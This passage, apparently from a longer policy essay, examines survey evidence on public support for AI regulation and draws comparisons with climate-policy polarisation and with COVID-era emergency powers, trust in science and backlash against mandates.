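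*Citizens’ Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain* (Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring distrust of elites. It reports a survey of 1,269 people in April 2025. Average support for regulating AI was 6.88 on a scale from 0 (totally against) to 10 (totally in favour), and about a third of respondents chose 10. People's views on the market and the state were the strongest predictor of support in the model, while where they placed themselves between left and right did not predict it.

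In the researchers' model, moving a person from the free-market end of that scale to the state-intervention end raised their support by 1.6 points. A libertarian would expect this pattern, but the effect is modest. Someone at the free-market extreme who was average in every other way would still slightly favour regulation.

The Spanish results on trust are mixed. People who trusted the European Parliament, felt close to the European Union's values or wanted experts to make decisions instead of the government were more supportive of AI regulation. But trust in Spain's own parliament made no clear difference, and people who thought politicians were incompetent were, if anything, slightly more supportive. Distrust of experts may therefore reduce support for regulation while distrust of politicians increases it, and anti-establishment voters are likely to distrust both.

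The Spanish and British findings on authoritarianism point the same way. In Spain, Miranda Olivares and colleagues found that people who could accept an authoritarian government were less supportive of AI regulation. In the British study, by Sippy and colleagues, laws reassured fewer people at the authoritarian end of the scale. Miranda Olivares and colleagues thought the two results conflicted, and cited the British study as linking authoritarianism to more support for regulation.

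Another European study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), found that people's support for legal requirements depended mainly on whether they thought the EU's current rules went far enough, and less on partisan cues. Politics mattered more among people who saw AI mainly as a risk. If the public pays more attention to AI's dangers, opinion could therefore become more partisan.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the United States. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults in the spring of 2021. They measured egalitarianism, aversion to risk, scepticism about technology and individualism, the belief that people should look after themselves without help or interference from society. Individualism is much closer to libertarianism than party or income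 is. The researchers' model explained 20 percent of the variation in support for government regulation when it included these four values, and 8 percent when it left them out.

Individualists were more supportive of using AI. Conservatives were more hesitant about using it but also less supportive of government regulation, so worry about a technology does not always lead people to want rules for it. The public was also much more supportive of managing AI "carefully" than of government regulation. The survey took place more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so these results may be out of date. But Lundgren and Tallberg's finding about economic ideology does not refute the one about individualists, because they did not measure individualism.

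### How voters respond to the power-grab argument

Most pollsters ask about AI rules without mentioning any drawbacks, but the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave its respondents a briefing and arguments from both sides before asking for their verdict. In its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults considered a plan for what is in effect a licensing system. The government or an approved third party would test AI programs before anyone could use them for important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or welfare benefits, and a program that failed could not go into general use.

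Respondents read five arguments against the plan. The table gives the share who found each one very or somewhat convincing.

| Argument against testing | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bureaucrats would get excessive power and could insert their own bias | 73% | 69% | 59% |
| Industry can deal with the risks faster than government | 69% | 60% | 58% |
| Companies are already liable for harm under existing law | 66% | 60% | 58% |
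| Companies that harm customers will lose them, so the market will solve the problem | 66% | 54% | 54% |
| Government should act only on clear evidence of a problem | 65% | 57% | 53% |

Republicans, Democrats and independents all found the argument about bureaucrats the most convincing of the five, and it was the last one they read before giving their verdict. Even so, 84 percent of Republicans, 81 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of independents favoured the plan. At least 57 percent of Republicans must have found the warning convincing and supported the plan anyway.

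One proposal would make companies tell the government, on request, how they had trained their AI. Two-thirds of Republicans were convinced by the argument that this would let officials search private property without a warrant, but 77 percent favoured the proposal. People can evidently accept that a rule gives officials too much power and still think it is worth having.

However, majorities in all three groups also found each of the five arguments for testing convincing, which means many respondents agreed with nearly everything they read. The two sides differ more in how many people found their arguments "very convincing". Only 28 percent of Republicans said this about the argument about bureaucrats, while 43 percent said it about an argument that companies recklessly cut corners on safety to make a profit.

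The plan was also easier to like than some of the bills before Congress. It addressed unfair decisions on loans and jobs, which people can easily imagine happening to them, and the briefing compared it to the familiar testing of new medicines. A proposal to let officials halt the training of a frontier model might get less support.

### Sponsors, wording and low salience

An organisation that pays for a poll usually chooses the questions and decides whether to publish the answers. Demand Progress and ARI wanted to show politicians that voters support AI rules. Fox News, the Associated Press and the university researchers were not campaigning for such rules, and they also found that most Republicans support them. The sponsors' interests therefore cannot explain the general result, though they may explain some of the most lopsided numbers.

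ARI's poll shows how much the available answers matter. One question offered Republicans a safety review like the one for new medicines, mandatory government approval before release, or "neither". Only 9 percent chose "neither", but both other answers were forms of strict oversight, and there was no option for people who were unsure. The result therefore doesn't support a claim that 91 percent of Republicans want the government to approve AI models. Another question let people choose voluntary testing by companies or no testing standards, and 29 percent of Republicans chose one of those. That figure is a fairer estimate of how many oppose mandatory rules.

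Some of ARI's questions also named Trump. One described pre-release testing as a plan he was considering, and 77 percent of Republicans supported it. Loyalty to Trump may have raised that figure, but 85 percent supported independent audits in a question that did not mention him. Testing and audits are different policies, so we can't tell from these two results how much his name affected support.

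Online panels also include people who click through the questions without reading them. More than four in ten of Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents failed a demanding attention test. When the researchers reanalyzed their experiment using only the people who passed, the preferences were slightly stronger, so careless answers had probably weakened the results rather than created them.

The larger doubt is how much voters care. In October 2026, Navigator asked people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, and 21 percent included AI, compared with 61 percent for inflation and 44 percent for jobs and the economy. People can tell a pollster they want more regulation of AI without basing their vote on it, and opinions they have hardly thought about may change once a politician they trust takes a side. A small group that cares intensely about government overreach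 could also influence Congress more than a large majority that cares a little about regulating AI.

AI is becoming more important to voters, though. In December 2025, only 7 percent ranked it among their top five issues. Over the next ten months, the share who wanted more regulation rose from 60 to 66 percent, so greater attention had not yet produced a backlash against rules. The final survey took place before the midterms, so it could not capture any reaction to the Democrats' victory.

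### Party is a poor stand-in for distrust

Most of the American polls sort people by party, but Uscinski and colleagues found almost no correlation between party and anti-establishment orientation. A Republican majority for AI rules could therefore include most of the party's distrustful voters or very few. Independents aren't a reliable stand-in for distrustful voters either. They were the least supportive group in the polls by Navigator and the Program for Public Consultation, but about as supportive as Democrats in those by Demand Progress and Fox News.

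None of these surveys included the anti-establishment scale. Some researchers have instead measured trust in particular institutions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust in the government and AI companies to control AI predicts support for slowdowns and bans. Measuring this trust is more useful than measuring party affiliation, but it does not distinguish someone who distrusts the current administration from someone who thinks every administration serves the same elite.

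People high on the anti-establishment scale tend to be poorer and less formally educated, so support among those groups is a rough guide to their views. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, 72 percent of people with incomes below $30,000 favoured the testing plan, compared with 87 percent of those above $150,000. Support was 75 percent among people with no education beyond high school and 93 percent among those with postgraduate degrees. If anti-establishment voters resemble other people with similar incomes and schooling, their support is somewhat below average, but most still favour the plan. That is a big assumption, because income and education are only modestly related to the scale.

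A pollster could test this directly and cheaply by putting the scale's eight statements in the same survey as questions about disclosure, testing, licensing and a pause, then checking whether support for these measures falls as distrust rises. The survey would also need questions about how much government should do, which the scale does not cover.

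## What the climate dispute shows about rejecting a remedy

American conservatives are more likely than liberals to doubt that people are heating the planet, and two of the explanations for this could also apply to AI. One is solution aversion, in which conservatives doubt the problem because they dislike the usual remedies, such as carbon taxes and regulation. The other is party cues, in which voters learn from the news which party wants to act on climate change, then side with their own. AI is still a low priority for most voters, so either process could change what they believe about its dangers.

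### Experiments on solution aversion

In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Campbell and Kay reported four studies. The first three used correlations and experiments to examine why Republicans doubt environmental science. The fourth tested whether liberals behave the same way about crime.

In the best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then evaluated a policy response that emphasised a carbon tax or other regulation, while others evaluated one that relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. *How ‘Solution Aversion’ and Global Warming Prescriptions Polarize the Climate Debate* (Revkin, 2014) quotes the results from a Duke University press release. Only 22 percent of Republicans who saw the regulatory policy thought temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55 percent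 of those who saw the market policy. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) gave a wider gap, 17 percent against 64 percent. Duke's figures are safer to use because they come from the researchers' own university, but the gap is large in both sources. Someone who expected a rise of 3 degrees would have counted as disagreeing with the statement, so the gap does not mean that a third of Republicans changed their minds about whether climate change is real.

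In the crime experiment, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was to loosen gun laws than when it was to tighten them. So solution aversion isn't limited to conservatives, and a left-wing voter might doubt an AI danger if the proposed remedy were, say, a larger military AI programme.

Campbell told Duke that, logically, a remedy should not influence whether people believe in the problem. The proposed remedy has no bearing on whether the climate is warming, but a reader who cannot check a forecast may reasonably consider the remedy when judging the forecaster. If people who have always wanted more regulation announce a danger that requires more regulation, a conservative has some reason to discount the announcement. Richard Ngo made a similar point about AI safety advocates when he said that outsiders sensibly look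 at who would gain power. The experiment cannot distinguish this caution from wishful thinking.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers adapted the experiment to COVID-19 in September 2020. They showed 438 Americans a one-minute video that emphasised either strict government measures or market competition. Both videos ended with the same two expert estimates of deaths by the end of the year, one if the public followed health guidelines and one if it did not. Participants then gave their own estimates.

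Conservatives expected more deaths after the market video, as solution aversion predicts, but only in the scenario where people followed the guidelines. Strong supporters of free markets showed the same pattern only in the scenario where people did not follow them. The theory does not obviously explain this difference, so the results support it only partly. The participants were also online volunteers, not a representative sample.

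Other results also support this idea. Graham Dixon of Ohio State University co-wrote a study in which conservatives became more accepting of climate change when they read about free-market remedies.

Zhou (2016) got a much more discouraging result. In March 2014 he gave 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents either a neutral sentence or a paragraph calling for action on climate change. The paragraphs connected the issue to free markets, national security, poverty or preparing for natural disasters, and Zhou attributed each to a fictional Republican or Democrat. None of the eight combinations worked. On the whole, people who read a paragraph were more opposed to government action and less willing to act themselves than those who read the neutral sentence. The effects were two to three times as large among those most interested in politics.

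Zhou's experiment tests solution aversion only indirectly, because he measured support for action instead of belief in the science. Every paragraph participants read also ended with a call for public action, which may have made the free-market version less appealing. Each of the nine groups had only about 53 people. A reader objected that the share of conservative voters who said the climate was changing had risen by 19 points in two years, to 47 percent, which is hard to explain if persuasion always backfires. Another reader answered that many of those voters probably meant that the climate has always changed.

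Rode and Ditto (2021), in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, reviewed the experiments and counted free-market remedies among the few promising approaches, but found that no approach worked consistently. Even good results may not hold outside a survey. In one experiment, calling a carbon tax a "carbon offset" removed the gap between the parties. In another, rewording a carbon policy affected survey answers but not real votes. Amodei's preference for "pacing" over "pause" might likewise help in a poll without winning many votes in Congress.

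Larger datasets also suggest that attempts at persuasion have modest effects. Across 76 experiments with about 76,000 participants, attempts to change climate attitudes moved them by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. If half the public were above some level of concern, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 53 percent. Support for policies moved less than belief in the problem, and attempts to spread doubt worked better than attempts to reduce it. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* reports that 11 approaches, tested on 51,224 people in 60 countries, showed no sign of affecting the beliefs of liberals and conservatives differently.

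Solution aversion is therefore probably real, but the jump from 22 to 55 percent is a poor guide to how much a better remedy would change people's minds.

### Following the party

About a third of Americans, most of them Republicans, dispute that people are causing climate change. Many activists, scholars and journalists blame a long campaign by conservatives and industry to mislead the public, according to the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group in California. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula instead emphasised the role of Democratic politicians, who featured prominently in the decades of American news coverage they analysed, with a clear message in favour of action. Republican voters became more doubtful as they heard more from Democrats. On this account, voters can form their views by reacting against the other side's leaders, even without guidance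 from their own.

Evidence from news coverage cannot fully separate this explanation from solution aversion. Democrats usually talked about climate change to promote taxes and regulation, so Republicans may have reacted more to the policies than to the people proposing them. To distinguish the two reactions, researchers have to vary the policy and the party proposing it independently.

Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) studied support for two climate policies. Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits. A revenue-neutral carbon tax returns the money to the public, so the government does not grow, and some conservative economists favour it. Democrats and Republicans both gave more support to whichever policy came from their own party, so Republicans supported the carbon tax less when Democrats proposed it, despite its conservative design.

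Van Boven and colleagues also found that most Republicans believed in climate change, though less strongly than Democrats did. Those who believed in it more strongly were much more likely to support a policy. Belief may lead to support, but Van Boven and colleagues pointed out that opposition to the policies might be reducing belief, as Campbell and Kay would expect.

Other experiments on party endorsement had less consistent results. Rode and Ditto describe one in which the effect was weaker among Republicans, and two in which Republican messengers did not reliably persuade Republicans. They suggest that an endorsement may work only when it concerns a specific policy. That would fit Zhou's experiment, in which the fictional Republican made a general appeal.

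The Green New Deal, a set of climate and jobs policies that Democrats promoted in 2019, shows how quickly party loyalty can override people's first opinion of a policy. Conservatives and liberals both liked the idea at first. Conservatives then turned against it, especially those who followed conservative media, while liberals came to like it more. Republicans turned against cap-and-trade more slowly. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed a 1990 law that used it to reduce acid rain, and John McCain promised it for carbon in his 2008 campaign. After Democrats passed a cap-and-trade bill in the House in 2009, Republicans attacked it as "cap and tax". If solution aversion were the only cause, Republicans should have kept supporting cap-and-trade, because it was still a market-based policy.

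### Populist attitudes and the French fuel tax

Party cues are a less obvious explanation for the views of people who distrust both parties. The political scientist Robert Huber found in British data that people with stronger populist attitudes were more sceptical about climate change and less supportive of environmental protection, and that left-right position did not account for this. In a later study in Austria, he and his colleagues traced part of the link to low trust in institutions and negative attitudes towards science. For these people, the objection may begin with distrust of the expert who announces the problem, before anyone has mentioned a remedy or a party.

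France had a large revolt against a climate policy in 2018. The government planned to raise fuel taxes in January 2019 by about 6.5 cents a litre for diesel and 2.9 cents for petrol, partly to reduce emissions. It had recently replaced the wealth tax with a narrower tax on property, so many people thought commuters were paying while the rich got a tax cut. On 17 November about 280,000 protesters in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts across the country. The government cancelled the increase less than three weeks later.

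Soon afterwards, the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed the French public about a gentler version, in which the government would raise the carbon tax and return all the money in equal payments to every adult. A large majority rejected it. People overestimated how much they would lose, wrongly thought the plan would hurt the poor most, and doubted it would reduce emissions. Opponents tended to dismiss evidence that they would gain. Distrust of whoever promised the payment may explain that reaction just as well as solution aversion does.

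Most French people rejected a higher carbon tax, but they accepted that climate change was real and supported other measures against it, such as stricter standards. In 2020 a citizens' assembly of 150 people chosen by lottery proposed 149 climate measures, none of which was a higher carbon tax.

AI rules are less likely to cause a revolt of this kind. Drivers notice a fuel tax every time they fill the tank, whereas a handful of companies would pay for testing frontier models, and people aren't charged when a company delays a model. The risk would be greater if a rule took away something people already use, such as a chatbot they rely on at work or an open model on their own computer, while leaving large companies with full access.

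### What each explanation predicts for AI

The parties have had decades to divide over climate change but not over AI, so experiments on issues where the left and right did not initially disagree are more relevant to AI. *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) reports four such experiments. People became divided over how serious a problem was once the researchers paired it with a liberal or conservative remedy. Some played the problem down because they disliked the remedy, while others exaggerated it because they liked the remedy, an effect the researchers call "solution attraction". The division came partly from a belief that one party can gain only if the other loses.

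Safety advocates should therefore worry about enthusiasm for their warnings as well as doubt. A progressive who wants to restrain billionaires has a motive to find the AI danger more convincing, and a conservative who notices this may become more sceptical of the danger.

Dislike of the other party can have a similar effect. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans’ Political Beliefs* reports that this dislike politicised seemingly neutral issues but had little influence on issues that were already political. The evidence comes from the pandemic, but it may apply to AI, which in 2026 was closer to a neutral issue than climate change was.

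The two explanations make different predictions about a Republican who favours free markets. Suppose either Trump or the Democrats propose one of two remedies, a federal licensing office or stricter liability for AI companies.

| Proposal | Solution aversion predicts | Party cues predict |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing, from Trump | More doubt about the danger | More support for the plan |
| Liability, from Trump | Less doubt about the danger | More support for the plan |
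| Licensing, from Democrats | More doubt about the danger | Less support for the plan |
| Liability, from Democrats | Less doubt about the danger | Less support for the plan |

Both explanations could be right, since one is mostly about belief in a problem and the other mostly about support for a policy. A survey that assigned these four proposals at random and measured both outcomes could show which explanation matters more. For now, the climate evidence slightly favors party cues as an explanation of policy support. Van Boven and colleagues varied both the party and the policy, and the party affected support for each policy.

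Applying solution aversion to anti-establishment voters takes more guesswork. Campbell and Kay varied how much government a remedy involved, which matters more to libertarians than to populists. An experiment to test whether populists also doubt problems because they dislike the remedies would need to vary who would run them.

Mowshowitz noticed that most critics of chip controls doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. Solution aversion may already explain part of this pattern, since these critics may doubt it because they fear the controls. But someone who first concluded that superintelligence was far away would also find the controls outrageous, because people would be giving up freedom for nothing. Ramez Naam, one of the critics, said what evidence would change his mind, which someone who only wanted to avoid an unwelcome policy would be unlikely to do.

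Revkin's advice was to stop combining science and policy in a single sentence. He recalled a 2011 event where a NASA scientist explained the physics of greenhouse gases and another speaker said, "We need strong global governance." Listeners could easily think that accepting the physics meant accepting world government. AI safety advocates do much the same when they go straight from a warning about extinction to a global treaty, and Peter Thiel has based a series of lectures on that step. If advocates described the danger first and then, separately, several possible remedies, listeners would have less reason to reject the warning along with the remedy. Because a suspicious audience will ask which remedy advocates want, this approach would not help if they seemed to be hiding it.

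### Where climate is a poor guide

Oil companies spent years funding groups that cast doubt on climate science. Someone who distrusts big business could take this resistance as a sign that regulation would restrain the industry. With AI, the heads of leading companies have asked for rules, so the same distrust can be a reason to oppose regulation, as it is for Hemingway and Coulter.

This contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Enron lobbied for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, because it expected to make money from trading emission permits and selling natural gas. ExxonMobil publicly supported a carbon tax for years, but in 2021 Greenpeace released a secret recording of an ExxonMobil lobbyist saying that such a tax would never happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil disowned the remarks. Parts of the AI industry, such as Andreessen Horowitz,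 have resisted rules much as oil companies did. A company's support for regulation is better evidence that it wants the rules when it backs a specific bill that might pass, as Anthropic did with California's SB 53.

The science of AI risk is also less settled than climate science. About 97 percent of published climate papers that take a position agree that people are causing global warming, and Campbell and Kay could compare their participants' answers with a scientific estimate. Researchers have shown that AI models can behave dangerously, but they disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance near zero may be mistaken but isn't rejecting a settled measurement, and calling their doubt solution aversion can become a way to avoid answering them.

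Telling people that experts agree might not change their views much. In the climate experiments that Rode and Ditto reviewed, it nearly always raised people's estimates of how many scientists agreed, but had mixed effects on what they themselves believed or supported. A few studies found that conservatives came to trust scientists less. A letter from worried AI researchers could meet the same response from people who see experts as part of the elite.

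Many Republican voters, unlike their party's climate sceptics, already accept that AI is risky and want rules for it. Their leaders also disagree in public. Trump signed a safety accord, Hawley and Blackburn have written bills, and Sacks and Cruz want fewer restrictions, so loyal Republicans have no single position to follow. Voters' support for rules may not last, since conservatives also liked the Green New Deal before they associated it with Democrats. If Trump turned against mandatory testing, Republican support for it could fall.

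## What pandemic policy shows about emergency powers and trust

Critics of AI rules also cite COVID-19, which most Americans experienced much more directly than climate policy. On expert advice, governments closed schools and businesses, restricted travel and made some people get vaccinated to keep their jobs. Gary Bauer, a conservative campaigner, asked in The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) whether the alarm about AI was "this election year's COVID". A social media user quoted in Strom's *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up* (2026) predicted that after COVID it would be hard to persuade people to let a worldwide elite control the most powerful technology.

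Bauer and Strom both accept that COVID was dangerous. Like many others, they complain that experts and politicians silenced people who objected and used the danger to justify powers that were too broad and lasted too long. In *AI Is COVID 2.0*, Shurk (2026) recalled that in 2020 even self-described libertarians told him a health emergency was too serious for people to question the authorities.

People worried about AI have also compared it to the pandemic. In February 2026, the founder of an AI writing company predicted a disruption "much bigger" than COVID in an essay that drew more than 60 million views in two days, according to RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026). Readers who resented the lockdowns more than they feared the virus may have taken the prediction as a warning about what governments would do.

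### How broad the powers were and how long they lasted

The United States never held an independent national inquiry into its pandemic response, so the best official evidence comes from other countries. New Zealand's royal commission had a second phase because critics thought the government under investigation had set the terms of the first too narrowly. In the first phase, the commission found that some vaccine mandates covered too many people and lasted too long, and in the second it broadly agreed.

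The Spinoff's *Covid-19 inquiry makes final findings on spending, mandates and lockdowns* reports that the vaccine mandates covered people who cared for their own relatives, which the High Court found unlawful. They also covered 12- to 17-year-olds who worked or volunteered in schools, although the government's advisers had said the risk of spread did not justify this. That advice never reached ministers. By July 2024, almost 25 percent of education workers who had refused vaccination were not employed, compared with 11 percent of those who got vaccinated early.

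New Zealand's Royal Commission on COVID-19 Lessons Learned concluded in *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026) that the country's response was good overall and that its early strategy saved many lives. The commissioners thought the 107-day Auckland lockdown of 2021 could probably have ended somewhat sooner with better planning. They also wrote that some people had "lost all faith in government" and remained hostile years later.

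The UK Covid-19 Inquiry mainly criticised the government for acting too late. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) cites modelling that suggests a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020. Milder restrictions imposed sooner might have made the compulsory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The inquiry also found that none of the UK's four governments had a plan for ending the lockdown when they imposed it.

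Supporters of AI rules could take the British finding as a reason to adopt modest rules now, before an accident leads to drastic ones. A critic could answer that officials who had no exit plan in 2020 might not have one for AI either.

In the United States, most stay-at-home orders ended by the middle of June 2020, but the legal emergencies lasted much longer. The federal national emergency ran from March 2020 to April 2023. California's lasted almost three years, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, kept his state's in force even longer. These declarations released federal money and made it easier for hospitals to bring in staff, and they did not always restrict anyone.

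The Brownstone Institute, founded by opponents of lockdowns, argues in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* that governments rarely give up powers they have claimed in the name of safety. But most democracies eventually gave up their COVID powers, and American courts took some away sooner. The Supreme Court ended a federal ban on evictions in August 2021 and blocked a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers in January 2022.

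The pandemic gave critics evidence that governments use emergency powers for purposes other than the original emergency. The Trump and Biden administrations both used a public health order called Title 42 to turn away migrants more than 2.5 million times, and it stayed in force until May 2023. Singapore's government promised to use data from its contact-tracing app only to trace infections, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could use it in criminal investigations. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government replaced its pandemic emergency in 2022 with a new one over the war in Ukraine and continued to rule by decree.

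New Zealand's decision-makers told the commission they had learned how important it was to give people an end date, RNZ reported. An AI emergency could be even harder to end. During the pandemic, officials could relax the rules as infections fell, but regulators have no similar count for judging when advanced AI has become safe.

### School closures

Critics of pandemic policy have strong evidence on schools. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the governments had not looked seriously enough at how closing schools would affect children's education and health. In the United States, the economist Rebecca Jack and her colleagues compared test results in 11 states before the pandemic and in 2021. The share of pupils passing maths fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Among districts in the same area, the fall was about 13 points larger in those that taught entirely online than in those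 that taught entirely in person.

Closing schools in March 2020, when nobody knew how easily children spread the virus, is easier to defend than keeping them closed a year later. The political scientists Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger found that local partisanship and the strength of teachers' unions explained districts' reopening decisions better than the severity of the outbreak did.

But this example fits poorly with fears of a central authority, because local school boards made most of these decisions, under pressure from parents and unions as well as health officials. Local control let districts try different policies, but it did not protect children in districts that chose badly.

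### Content moderation

In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts claiming that people had made the virus, although its origin was still an open question. It dropped the policy that May, after the theory that the virus had leaked from a laboratory gained more serious attention. Several American intelligence agencies have since judged a laboratory origin more likely, though none with high confidence.

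Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2024 that Biden administration officials had "repeatedly pressured" his company for months to remove COVID posts, including jokes. He also said the company made the final decisions. Two states and several individuals sued the government over such pressure, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the pressure was legal.

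Facebook's removal of some anti-vaccine content may not have achieved much. David Broniatowski and colleagues found in *Science Advances* that overall engagement with such content did not fall, and that Facebook also removed some pro-vaccine posts.

During COVID, officials pressed Facebook to remove posts even though they had no formal power over what it published. This supports the fear that licensing would give officials leverage over AI companies, because a company would find such pressure harder to resist if the same government could block the release of its next model. A rule that only requires developers to publish their test results carries much less of this risk.

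### Trust in scientists and health agencies

Republicans lost a great deal of confidence in scientists during the first two years of the pandemic, while Democrats lost very little. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports how many Americans have at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest. The latest survey, in October 2025, included 5,111 adults.

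| Confidence in | April 2020 | December 2021 | October 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists, among Republicans | 85% | 63% | 61% | 65% |
| Scientists, among Democrats | 91% | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Medical scientists, among Republicans | 85% | 66% | 66% | 69% |
| Medical scientists, among Democrats | 92% | 90% | 88% | 90% |

Most Republicans still have confidence in scientists, but the share with "a great deal" of confidence fell from 27 percent in April 2020 to 13 percent in October 2025. Americans as a whole still trust scientists far more than business leaders or elected officials, two groups that would have a large say in AI policy.

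Trust in the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) fell even faster among Republicans. The health research group KFF found that 90 percent of Republicans trusted the CDC for information about the virus in April 2020, but only 60 percent did in September, while Trump was still president. Democrats' trust fell later, and by early 2026, after Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had changed the agency's vaccine policies, only a little over half of them trusted it on vaccines. People seem to judge an agency partly by who runs it, as they do with AI regulation.

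The pandemic may not have caused all of the fall in Americans' confidence in science. *The surprising truth about trust in science* describes that fall as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. The timing suggests that COVID policy contributed, but these surveys cannot separate the effects of mandates and closures from the effects of what politicians and the media said about them.

### Anti-establishment voters during the pandemic

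Party is also a poor measure of anti-establishment orientation. The political scientists Adam Enders and Joseph Uscinski analyzed an October 2020 survey of 1,947 American adults and concluded that this orientation predicted conspiracy beliefs about COVID, the QAnon movement and election fraud better than left-right identity did (Dolan, 2021, *Scientists uncover a psychological factor that explains support for QAnon*).

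Their detailed results on COVID are less clear-cut. They asked about three theories involving Trump, including that he had faked his infection and that a group had infected him on purpose. With other traits held constant, respondents at the top of the anti-establishment scale agreed with these theories more than those at the bottom, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Left-right identity made a larger difference for all three, with the right favouring the theory of deliberate infection and the left favouring the theory that he faked it. Anti-establishment orientation was the stronger predictor of QAnon beliefs, such as that Satan worshippers control the government.

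There is weak evidence that populist attitudes also affected how people responded to health rules. *The association between populist-aligned views and engagement with public health interventions* (Conway-Moore, Birch and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies that surveyed the same people at least twice. In general, people who distrusted governments, scientists or health bodies were later less likely to get vaccinated or support restrictions. The reviewers rated their certainty as low or very low. They also counted any distrust of government or science as populism, so many of the people in these studies may not have been populists.

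In one study from the review that comes especially close to the power-grab argument, 1,130 Polish adults reported up to four times between May and December 2020 whether they feared that the government would make pandemic restrictions permanent. When someone's fear rose, their compliance with precautions tended to fall afterwards, and when their compliance fell, their fear tended to rise. General trust in government was not significantly linked to compliance. A specific fear about how long powers will last can therefore matter even when general distrust does not, which is a reason to take such fears about AI rules seriously.

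Who held power mattered in the United States. In another study from the review, Americans who trusted their state health department in March 2020 were more likely to get vaccinated later, while those who trusted Trump's White House were less likely to. *Survey of awareness, attitudes, and compliance with COVID-19 measures among Vermont residents* (Vatovec and Hanley, 2022) found that party affiliation was a main factor in compliance among 2,208 Vermont adults.

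Anti-elite attitudes do not always make people resist rules. *Anxious and Angry*, a study of emotional reactions to the virus, found that people with stronger populist attitudes supported hygiene measures more, with a correlation of 0.31, and reported following them more. They were also more anxious about the virus, which may explain both findings. Distrustful people who are frightened of AI might likewise want strict rules.

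### Laws that limited emergency powers

By September 2021, at least 26 American states had passed laws that permanently weakened officials' public health powers, according to a count by Kaiser Health News. Some limited how long a governor's emergency could last, and others stopped health officers from requiring masks or closing businesses.

- In Pennsylvania, voters narrowly approved a constitutional amendment in May 2021 that ends a governor's emergency declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.
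- In Kentucky, the Republican legislature limited many of the Democratic governor's emergency orders to 30 days without its approval.
- In Ohio, Republican legislators overrode their own party's governor to gain the power to cancel health orders.
- In New York, the Democratic legislature withdrew the special powers it had given the Democratic governor, Andrew Cuomo.

Republicans passed most of these laws, but in Ohio and New York, legislators acted against a governor of their own party. Defenders of emergency powers can cite all four states as evidence that democracies take such powers back. Critics can reply that this took a year or more, and that by then some people had lost their businesses because of the restrictions.

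Some of the new laws may make the next emergency more dangerous, because a legislature can take weeks to meet and vote. A few also limit private parties as well as the state. In 2025 Idaho barred most businesses from turning people away for refusing a vaccine or other medical treatment. This protects individuals from pressure, and populists worried about coercion by companies may see it as a success, but a strict libertarian would object that it restricts what private owners can do.

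Official inquiries recommended a more moderate response. The New Zealand commission wanted Parliament to define pandemic powers and their limits before the next emergency. The British inquiry proposed time limits on such powers and regular reports on how governments use them, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). Legislators writing AI laws could borrow these ideas, for example by adding sunset clauses.

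### The pandemic agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) agreement on pandemics raised the same fear of world government that Peter Thiel has expressed about AI. The agreement is meant to help countries prepare for pandemics and to give poorer ones better access to vaccines. In May 2024, all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden to reject the draft, and Republican governors warned that the WHO could gain control over American health policy. Trump pulled the United States out of the negotiations on his first day back in office. The WHO's members adopted the agreement in May 2025 after a committee vote of 124 to 0. Eleven countries abstained, including Italy, Poland and Slovakia, whose populist prime minister, Robert Fico, had demanded a vote.

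The agreement states that the WHO cannot order a country to change its laws, impose a lockdown or require vaccinations, so fears that it would are wrong about the final text. Some opponents had other complaints, such as the agreement's cost or its demands on drug companies, and many did not trust the WHO to stay within its limits. Written limits may reassure very few people who already distrust the institution.

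Opposition to an AI treaty could be more justified than opposition to the WHO agreement, which leaves enforcement to national governments. The AI deal in *Plan A* would let the United States and China halt each other's AI chips, so its supporters could not truthfully promise that no foreign government would gain power over Americans.

### Does COVID explain distrust of AI rules?

No study appears to have tested whether people's experience of the pandemic made them distrust AI rules. The claim that it did rests on analogies drawn by commentators, most of whom already opposed the rules. Some of them rely mainly on other arguments. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, objects to hasty regulation, but he argues mainly that AI is a tool with many uses, which existing laws can mostly cover.

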